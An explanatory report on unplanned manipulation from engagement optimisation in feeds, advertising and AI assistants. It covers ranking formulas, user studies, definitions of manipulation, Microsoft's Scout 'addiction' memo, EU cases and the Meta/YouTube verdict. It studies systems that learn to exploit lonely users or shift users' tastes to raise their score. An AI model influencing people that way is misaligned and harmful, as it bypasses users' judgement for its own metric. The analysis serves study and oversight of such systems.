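# Unplanned manipulation from engagement optimisation across recommender and AI systems

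## What engagement-optimised systems measure and where it departs from what people want

Engagement optimisation is the practice of adjusting a digital service so that people use it more. Engagement here means recorded use, such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time, session length and return visits. Companies raise it by training software on records of past use and by running A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare the results. Operators of social media feeds, advertising systems and chatbots can all use these methods, each for its own reasons.

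A manipulative effect is a change in belief, preference or behaviour that comes from exploiting or bypassing a person's judgement or self-control, whether or not anyone intends it. If some of what keeps people on a service does so by bypassing their self-control, a company that optimises for engagement will partly optimise for that, even if no employee has noticed. How much this matters depends on how far engagement differs from what people want.

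### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. Much of what is publicly known about how large ones work comes from X, formerly Twitter, which released a good part of the code behind its For You feed in 2023 and has updated it since.

When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of the code and found that it collects about 1,700 of them. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from accounts the software finds through models of people's interests and past interactions.

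A prediction model then estimates how the user would respond to each candidate post. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version in detail. That version takes in several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post, and returns a list of probabilities: that the user will reply, retweet, like, click on the author's profile, watch the video, or give negative feedback such as "not interested".

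Next the software combines the probabilities into one score by multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(retweet) + 0.5 × P(like) + …

In an invented example, a holiday photo has a 30% chance of a like, 5% of a retweet and 1% of a reply. With weights of 0.5, 1 and 13.5 for those responses, it scores 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.335. A provocative claim has a 4% chance of a like, 1% of a retweet and 3% of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.435. The claim ranks above the photo, though far fewer people would like it. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the one for replies from 13.5 to 5.0. If the other weights stay as they were, the photo now scores 0.25 and the claim 0.18, so the order flips with the same users and posts. Li and Gao point out that the platform forecasts how likely a response is, but sets its weight by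 judging what the response is worth.

Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that a classifier has flagged as unsafe, and a last step adds advertisements. The system logs what the user does while scrolling, and those records become training data for the next version of the prediction model.

Outsiders know more about the general form of this process than about its settings. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the running system depends on a model, list or value that X did not release, and the parts that decide ranking and filtering were among the hardest to inspect. The weights also change often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted soon after the first release. According to the description X published with its 2026 code, a model based on Grok, the company's language model, now predicts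 the engagement probabilities, but the final score is still a weighted combination of them.

The formula is only the lowest level at which a company can optimise. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and distinguished four levels. Company goals, such as daily active users and revenue, are at the top. Team goals come next, and a company checks them over six to twelve months against a group of users who did not get the new features. Launch decisions are third and usually rest on an A/B test of one or two weeks. The ranking weights are last. A company can therefore launch a design feature unrelated to the weights, such as video autoplay, because it raised use in a two-week test.

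### The same loop elsewhere, and the money behind it

In an advertising auction, the system predicts how likely the user is to click or buy for each advert, typically multiplies that by the advertiser's bid, and shows the advert with the highest result. A notification system chooses which message to send and when, then logs whether the user came back. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* compares notifications that arrive at irregular intervals to a slot machine, because unpredictable rewards are especially good at forming habits.

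A chatbot selects from possible answers, and ratings, conversation length and return visits can all be used to measure its success. The Centre for Future Generations also points to features around the answer, such as suggested prompts and follow-up questions, that make it easier to continue than to stop. Chatbots and feeds are also becoming less technically distinct. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling investors that the company is merging large language models, the type used in chatbots, with the systems that recommend posts and select adverts on Facebook and Instagram.

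A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, because they see more adverts. *Addictive online design* (2026), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, identifies this incentive as a reason for designs that aim to hold attention.

### Why use is a poor guide to what people want

Companies rank by engagement partly because it makes money and partly because they can observe it. A platform has billions of records of what people did, but very few of whether they were glad of it afterwards. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* reports that researchers who study X's feed think platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure.

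Economists call the underlying assumption revealed preference: what people choose shows what they want. The main alternative is stated preference, which means asking them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, set out the weaknesses of both. People do not always choose well by their own lights, and in surveys they may give untrue answers or answers that depend on the wording. They also cite a formal result with awkward consequences for anyone who works from logs: behaviour alone cannot tell an observer both what a person prefers and how rationally that person acts. Two hours of scrolling fits someone who loves the feed, and it fits someone who meant to stop after ten minutes. To tell the two apart an analyst has to assume something about what is good for people. (A recommender may also change what its users like, which makes the inference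 harder still.)

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content" (quoted in Cunningham et al.).

### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this intuition mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They begin with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly emptied. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A host who goes by consumption alone will refill it either way.

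In the model each user consists of an impulsive self, which reaches for the next item if the current one appeals to it, and a reflective self, which weighs whether the time is well spent. The authors count only the reflective self's gains as the user's welfare. Four quantities describe a session:

- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
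- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the probability, after each item, that the impulsive self takes the next one before the reflective self has any say. The authors call this the content's "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. Once that interest has gone the user would like to leave, but the impulsive self may keep going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs W in lost time and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together:

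average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Now suppose a company can fill its feed with four kinds of video. Let W = 1 and v = 2 throughout.

| Kind of video | q | p | Average session (items) | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Moreish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Very moreish | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| Lastingly interesting | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

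A company that compares session lengths will choose the very moreish videos, which hold people longest but leave them no better off than if they had stayed away. It also cannot tell the moreish videos from the lastingly interesting ones, because both produce sessions of three items, even though the interesting ones are worth three times as much to the user.

If the company pushes p above 2/3, the expected benefit falls below zero, the reflective self stops opening the app, and the average session drops from four items to none. The metric rises steadily and then collapses, with no warning in between. (Real users differ in what else they could be doing, so a real platform would probably see some of them leave earlier.)

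Kleinberg et al. model a company that wants only to make its users happy but goes wrong because it treats session length as a measure of their happiness. A profit motive would give the company another reason to optimise for session length.

Content that tempts people is often content they also enjoy, so in the model moreishness is not always harmful and engagement is not always misleading. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + 2p, and keep q at 1/2. As p goes from 0 to 1/2, the net benefit rises from 2 to 3 and sessions get longer, so a company that pursues engagement also benefits its users. Beyond that point session length keeps growing, to about 7.4 items at p = 0.84, while the benefit falls to zero. Session data do not show where the benefit starts to fall.

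It is debatable whether the reflective self should define welfare, as it does in the model. Franklin and colleagues observe that some people feel their true preferences come out in the more emotional and spontaneous parts of life. Someone who laughs at videos for an hour and disapproves of it the next morning has not obviously made a mistake. The model also assumes that users can predict fairly well what a visit will be worth to them. It shows that the gap can arise, but measurement is needed to establish how large it is.

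### Twitter's ranking against what users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what people said they wanted to see. The researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension copied and hid the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each participant. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

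Participants valued the ranked tweets more than the recent ones by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), a very small difference. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. But they valued ranked political tweets less than recent ones, by 0.18 SD. The same kind of ranking has a much larger effect on use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which people who kept a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than people with the ranked feed.

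The ranked tweets also contained more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility from either political side towards the other (0.24 SD). After reading them, participants felt angrier (0.27 SD), somewhat happier (0.12 SD) and worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD).

Milli and her co-authors then built a third feed for each participant from the tweets that person had rated most highly. This feed was less angry and partisan than Twitter's ranking. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Ranking tweets by what people say they want therefore does not necessarily produce a feed that is good for public debate.

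The study has limits that affect how far its numbers can be trusted. The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, whereas a platform has thousands to choose from. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the ratings describe a single moment. Rating twenty tweets one by one is also more deliberate than scrolling, though this was partly intended, since the researchers wanted people's considered judgement.

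Later work on X supports a similar conclusion using a different measure. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared users' feeds with their personal values, using a standard list of 19 values, including humility and hedonism. Stanford University (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the For You feed than posts that matched them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) adds that the effect was stronger for Democrats, for unclear reasons, and describes users being drawn into fights in the replies.

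Li and Gao class replies as slow, thoughtful engagement and likes as quick reactions. They propose that X should hold back a post until its predicted thoughtful engagement passes a threshold, which in their simulation shifted exposure away from unreliable sources. But if many replies are arguments that people regret joining, a high reply rate is weak evidence of thoughtful engagement.

### How much use comes from self-control problems

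The gap between engagement and what people want includes regret about time spent as well as regret about individual tweets. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured regret about time in a field experiment. About 2,000 American adults, recruited through Facebook and Instagram adverts in 2020, installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which the average participant spent 153 minutes a day.

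The researchers randomised two treatments separately. One group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Current use therefore increases later use, which economists call habit formation.

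The other treatment tested self-control by giving participants a tool for setting their own daily limits on each app, with no payment for using it. People who already use an app as much as they intend don't need such a tool, but 78% of participants set limits that would restrict their use and kept them until the last weeks of the study. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

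The study's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, combines these results with an economic model. The 22 minutes is the direct effect of letting people hold themselves to a plan. Because each day's excess use also strengthens the habit, the long-run effect is larger, at 48 minutes a day in the model. Unlike the 22-minute figure, this estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. However, the surveys walked participants through setting their limits, and according to the study, simply offering the tool would probably have reduced use by less than 22 minutes.

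Self-control problems increase use much more for some people than for others. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later review of the same data, reports that these problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. Participants in the control group also underestimated their future use by about 4%. The error is small, but an error in this direction would keep people returning to a service after it had stopped being worth their time.

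The experiment does not show how much of the 48 minutes comes from engagement optimisation. Web browsers are among the six apps, and people had trouble with self-control long before recommender systems. But the experiment does establish that people would have ruled out in advance a substantial part of the use these companies record. A system trained to increase use cannot exclude that part based on those records alone. The data also predate the spread of short-form video across platforms, which Allcott and colleagues think may be among the most engaging designs in social media.

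### The case for engagement, and the signals platforms add to it

The same researchers also provide the strongest evidence in engagement's favour. They estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the benefit users get from individual platforms, beyond what they pay, range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. People can therefore use a platform more than they would like and still be much better off with it. Cutting back also brought only modest gains. The group paid to use the apps less reported a 0.09 SD improvement in well-being, mostly through better concentration, and the smaller change in the group with limits was not statistically significant.

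Defenders of ranking can also argue that some measures of engagement are better than others. Participants in a workshop reported by Cunningham and colleagues agreed that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or saving a post, are better than quick ones at predicting whether people keep returning. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the longer run more people came back.

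Platforms also use signals other than engagement. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already asked users about individual items, for example whether a post was worth their time. Only a tiny share of users see such questions, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Even a signal that weak can be useful across billions of posts. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

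Quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is looking at it, have a better record, but their benefits can take months to appear. At both YouTube and Facebook, a decision based on a two-week test would have been wrong. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and was higher than in the comparison group after three months. Facebook did roughly the reverse, removing several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Their activity was slightly up after a month but down after two years.

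User controls have less effect, mainly because few people use them. Most platforms said only a few percent of users do. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default.

Some researchers have tried giving people more control over the whole feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feed to promote, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement-based one. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) readily distinguished content that draws engagement from content they thought an ideal feed should put first.

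Two things limit what the added signals can fix. First, companies use them partly because of advertisers and regulators, but the benefit the workshop could document best was that they keep people coming back. It would be harder to make the case for a signal that made users better off but led them to visit less. Second, ranking changes barely affect broad outcomes. Most had no detectable effect on satisfaction with the platform, and even large ones typically shifted well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that ranking has no effect on these outcomes, because experiments on individual users leave out how publishers change what they produce.

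## Whether influence can be manipulative when nobody intends it

Ranking by engagement can favour content that bypasses people's self-control without anyone choosing that result. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such influence manipulation, and a hypothetical case shows where they differ. A company trains a video feed to increase watch time. The system learns that people who rarely get messages and who open the app late at night will watch gambling videos for a long time. It has no category for loneliness, but it shows the videos to lonely people, and some of them start to gamble. The engineers are unaware of both the pattern and its effects.

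### Definitions with and without intent

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that is intentional and covert and that works by exploiting weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The feed exploits a weakness, and users can't see how it picks videos. But nobody meant to exploit loneliness, so on the natural reading the company has built a dangerous product but has not manipulated anyone. If intending to make people watch for longer were enough, the intention condition would be very easy to meet, because nearly everyone who designs a product intends to influence its users somehow.

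On Marcia Baron's less demanding view, a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how to reach it, but need not be aware of manipulating. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known risk, so whether the company was reckless depends on what it knew about feeds in general. If its researchers had warned that ranking by watch time can favour compulsive viewing, and it launched the feed without checking, it was probably reckless even though nobody had heard of the gambling videos. It was not reckless if nobody had any reason to suspect a problem.

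On Michael Klenk's account, carelessness is enough for manipulation: someone manipulates by trying to get another person to do something without caring whether the method shows that person real reasons to do it. A feed trained only on watch time fits this from its first day, since its score is the same whether viewers stay because the videos are good or because they cannot stop. But such a feed also fits if it happens to keep the same people up with excellent cooking videos. Klenk's test concerns how the company chose its method, so it doesn't distinguish this feed from one that viewers cannot stop watching. A defender might accept this and say that the company was careless in both cases but got a good result by luck in one. That is a reasonable view of fault, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which feed needs fixing.

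Zachary Kenton and colleagues, writing about AI systems that use language, define manipulation without reference to intent. Their definition depends on whether the person's response benefits the system, for example by raising its score, and on how the influence affected the person, for example by bypassing rational deliberation. The gambling feed counts as manipulative if its viewers are no longer deliberating when they watch. A novel that makes its readers cry might also count, and Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad for this reason.

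There is also an argument for keeping some form of intent in the definition of manipulation, which *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) applies to machines. Many systems try things at random while they learn. If one of these trials happened to influence a user covertly and harmfully and also raise the system's score, a definition without intent would count it as manipulation, even though the system did it once by accident and may never do it again.

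Separating the effect on viewers from the blame for it resolves some of this disagreement. The feed has had a manipulative effect on the lonely viewers, who are equally badly off whatever the engineers knew. Whether anyone manipulated them is a question about fault, so intent, recklessness and carelessness matter, as they do elsewhere in ethics. A company can also be responsible for repairing an effect it is not to blame for. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when the systems act in ways nobody predicted.

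### What a researcher could measure

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes on which accounts of manipulation differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They consider how a researcher could measure each in a machine, but don't settle on a definition of their own.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its score in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether any path runs from the system's choices, through the user's state of mind, to the score. The incentive is stronger when the system has more power over users, because its influence can then raise the score more. It is also stronger when the system is scored over a longer period. A feed scored on months of use could make someone addicted through many small steps, which it couldn't do with a single video. A system can have this incentive without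 having learned to influence people, because it may have had too little data or training. It can also learn manipulative behaviour without the incentive. For example, a language model can pick up manipulative phrasing by imitating novels and internet posts, even if the phrasing doesn't raise its score.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to capture whether a system reliably acts on its incentives, without claiming that the system has a mind. In their sense, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as planning how that behaviour will affect its objective. Henry Ashton, a co-author of the paper, has proposed a more exact version with four conditions: the system has alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result.

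Under Ashton's conditions, the gambling feed intends the long sessions but not the gambling. It could have shown other videos, it records how long people watch, it predicted that these videos would keep these people watching, and long sessions raise its score. The gambling happens on other sites and never enters its records. The condition about foresight is difficult to check because many systems have no explicit model of the world that a researcher could read. Testing behaviour may be easier. Engineers could alter the training data so that gambling videos no longer keep lonely users watching, retrain the feed and see whether it drops the videos. If it does, it was showing them because they kept those users watching.

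Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can measure it by testing how well users predict what the system will do. Asking users directly can give misleading answers, because they may be wrong about how a feed works, and a question about a particular influence can prompt them to say they were aware of it. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. An influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't.

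That division works badly for failures of self-control. Most participants in the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues chose to limit their own use, so many of them evidently knew that the apps kept them longer than they wanted. Nobody coerced them, since they could have put the phone down. The same is true of a lonely user who understands exactly what the feed is doing and still watches until four in the morning. An account that requires manipulation to be covert would have to exclude this case, or say that knowing about an influence in general is different from noticing it as it happens.

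Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing users with how they were before they joined is a poor method, because people change anyway and many changes are good, such as becoming better informed by a news feed. Some researchers try to estimate how people would have changed without the recommender system, but "without" could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. If gambling promoters post mostly at night, a chronological feed would also show lonely users plenty of gambling videos, so the measured harm would be smaller. Even with a good baseline, someone has to judge which changes are bad. People also disagree about whether manipulation has to be harmful. For example, making everyone an organ donor unless they opt out takes advantage of inertia, and many people think it does good.

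Some researchers have proposed counting every intentional influence as manipulation, which would avoid these judgements. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster, because such software is meant to change what pupils believe. For recommender systems, they prefer to start from users' own views. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and, after their habits change, whether they approve of the change. The company would still decide whether to act on the answers, and may lose money if it does.

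### When the company knows

A company can learn more about its feed's effect on users without changing the feed. The three most important cases are that nobody at the company knew of the effect, that the company learned of it and kept it, and that the company wanted it from the start. Definitions of manipulation that refer to the manipulator's state of mind disagree mainly about the first case.

| | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Baron | Klenk |
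|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew | Not manipulation | Manipulation only if the company ignored a known risk of this kind | Manipulation, if the company did not care why people watched |
| The company found out and kept it | Arguable | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| The company wanted it | Manipulation, if covert | Manipulation | Manipulation |

The "arguable" entry reflects an old distinction between intending a result and merely foreseeing it. A company that finds the gambling pattern and leaves it alone may say that it wants watch time and regrets the other effects. But that excuse is weak if the extra watch time comes from exploiting lonely people and the company keeps the feature to get that time.

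It can be hard to tell whether a company knew how its system was influencing users. A team that runs a two-week A/B test can see that a change increased use, but not why. The company can then keep the change for years without finding out how it affects people. It may also have records that would show this and never look at them.

Internal documents sometimes settle the question of intent, and several became public during the trial of Meta and Google in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, said that she had used YouTube from the age of 6 and Instagram from 11, and that they had worsened her mental health. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), her lawyers showed jurors a Meta document whose author argued that to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens".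 A second memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

These documents are evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew that children below its own age limit were returning often. They don't establish that anyone chose a feature because it would defeat a child's self-control. Mark Zuckerberg testified that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product if they felt they weren't having a good experience. His question relies on the revealed-preference assumption, but in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people keep using a product past the point where they would like to leave.

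### Microsoft's Scout memo

Microsoft's AI assistant Scout, which can act for its user in programs such as Outlook and Word, is a case where someone did write the aim down. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* reported on an internal strategy document with three phases, "from addictive app to agentic platform". The first was to "make people addicted", with new functions to follow. Employees had been testing the tool since March.

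Kotaku reported that the document credits two Microsoft executives, Omar Shahine and Jakob Werner, along with AI. Shahine is a corporate vice president who leads the project and wrote the public announcement of Scout. The document also describes users who would "depend on it daily" and presents high retention and intensity of use among staff as a success.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, rejected the aim within days. *Should AI Be Addictive?* (Battelle, 2026) quotes his message to staff, "This is absolutely a non goal!" He added that the company was doing "the exact opposite". Kotaku reports that he said the people behind the document might want to work elsewhere. Frank Shaw, the company's head of communications, said the goal was to give users more time back, not more screen time.

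The document is good evidence that the leaders of one product wanted heavy, habitual use, but much weaker evidence of manipulation. "Addicted" may be office slang for finding a tool too useful to give up, and Kotaku, though hostile to Microsoft, also takes the word to mean dependence rather than compulsion. People might come to depend on Scout because it saves them an hour a day or because it has become hard to work without it, and retention figures would look the same in both cases.

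The episode also complicates the idea of a company's intent. A vice president set one aim and the chief executive, Nadella, disowned it. If the team still chooses features by how many people return each day, it may get the result Nadella rejected, and he could truthfully say he never wanted it. Battelle points out that Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies, so the wish for habitual users does not come only from selling adverts.

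### European law and missing intent

Lawmakers face the same difficulty as philosophers, because a company can nearly always deny that it meant to manipulate. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act addresses this by banning AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

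The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the word "purposefully" to the technique, which largely removes the intent requirement that the word seems to reintroduce. Under the guidelines, a technique qualifies if its objective aim is to undermine free choice, even if the system learned it from training data, or from human feedback that rewards it, without the provider meaning it to. The gambling feed could therefore fall under the ban on manipulative techniques, though a regulator would have to prove both the impaired decisions and the harm. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities fits less well, because loneliness is probably not a "social situation" under the Act.

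The Digital Services Act instead requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that arise from their design and use (Articles 34 and 35). Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri explain in *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that these risks include serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and that a recital to the Act mentions interface designs that stimulate behavioural addiction. A platform breaches these duties if it fails to look for a risk or fails to act on it, so not knowing about a risk is a poor defence.

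The European Commission has made preliminary findings on addictive design under these articles against two companies, TikTok and Meta. On 6 February 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender system. It said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss to be much help. The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks.

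On 10 July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It again said that the company had disregarded available information about minors' use at night, and that it had not considered how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. It asked for a recommender system that is "less engagement-oriented". In neither case did the Commission accuse the company of wanting to addict anyone. If the Commission is right, both companies had the relevant data and failed to take account of them.

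A further finding against TikTok resembles the gambling feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, raises the concern that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, describes Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some including suicidal ideation, in less than an hour. A rule that shows people more of what they watch would be enough to produce this, and the same rule works well for someone who likes gardening.

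Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that in February a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. In November TikTok called the new findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and pointed to the control it gives users over their feeds. Meta has the right to inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. By mid-November 2026 the Commission had not issued a final decision on addictive design against either company. Such a decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

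Critics of the findings mostly attack their legal basis. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Digital Services Act neither prohibits nor defines addictive design, and that asking for a less engagement-oriented recommender system challenges the purpose of such a system. Julian Morgan, in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), thinks the harm is real but doubts that the case would survive in court. European law allows penalties only under rules clear enough for a company to foresee what they require, and nobody could have inferred a duty to switch off autoplay from Articles 34 and 35. The Commission did not issue guidelines first, though it could have.

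Morgan expects the findings to work mainly as pressure for a negotiated redesign. In the Commission's case against X, the final decision came about seventeen months after the preliminary findings. At the same pace, TikTok would get its decision on addictive design in mid-2027 and Meta at the end of that year, before any appeal. The duty's open wording allows the Commission to act on effects that nobody planned or foresaw, but it also makes it hard for a company to know in advance what the duty requires.

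### What the Los Angeles jury found

A Los Angeles Superior Court jury reached a verdict in KGM's case on 25 March 2026. According to *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jurors found that Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing KGM harm. They also found that Meta failed to warn of a danger that it knew about or reasonably should have known about. They gave the same answers about YouTube. Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with KGM on every question.

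Negligence does not require intent. A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would, so it can be negligent about a danger it never noticed but should have. The question about warnings likewise covers both a company that knew and one that should have known, so a yes could mean the jurors believed either. California uses almost the same wording for ordinary products (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. VF-1205. Products Liability*, 2023).

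The jurors went further when they considered punitive damages. On the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, they found clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". In California law, malice means intending to injure someone or engaging in despicable conduct with conscious disregard for other people's safety. Oppression also involves conscious disregard, and fraud involves deliberate deception or concealment. The finding therefore implies more than an oversight and is consistent with a company knowing of a danger and carrying on, but it doesn't establish that either company set out to make children addicted. Michigan Public reported that jurors found the apps "deliberately built to be addictive", which goes beyond anything on the forms.

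The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, so Meta's share of the $6 million total was $4.2 million. TikTok and Snapchat had settled with KGM before the trial. The sums are small for companies this large, but about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending at the time.

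Both companies dispute the verdict. At trial they cited medical records indicating abuse at home and noted that KGM's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Meta calls teenagers' mental health "profoundly complex" and rejects any link to one app alone, while Google says YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its appeal in July, and YouTube said it would also appeal.

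The case also does not settle how an American court would treat an effect that a system learned by itself. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so KGM's lawyers focused on features that people at the companies had designed and could have left out, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The gambling feed's fault lies instead in which videos it showed to whom, and a company would probably argue that such a complaint is about content.

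## How a recommender system learns to change its users

KGM's lawyers built their case on features that people had designed. A feed can also affect its users in ways nobody designed, because a system that predicts behaviour can raise its score in two ways. It can learn more about what a user likes, or it can make the user easier to predict. Suppose a news feed cannot predict whether a reader will click on football or local politics. Its predictions will improve once it has more data about her. They will also improve if it shows her so much football that she stops caring about politics, or if the readers it predicts badly get bored and leave.

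*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a learning system's incoming data caused by the system's own behaviour. A feed can cause such a shift by changing the mix of users or the tastes of those who stay. If a crash-prediction program trained in summer is used in winter snow, its data also shift, but the shift is not auto-induced because the program did not cause the snow. Auto-induced shift can be welcome. An effective collision alarm makes drivers brake, so its later data contain fewer collisions, as intended.

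Krueger and his co-authors distinguish between an incentive that is present, one that is revealed to a learner, and one that the learner pursues. An incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, a feed has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers if other readers are easier to predict. A model that gets no information about how its choices affect the mix of readers will not learn to do this, so the incentive stays hidden. A change in how the company trains or selects its models can reveal the incentive, but the model may still fail to learn which articles drive those readers away.

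### The next click and the sum over time

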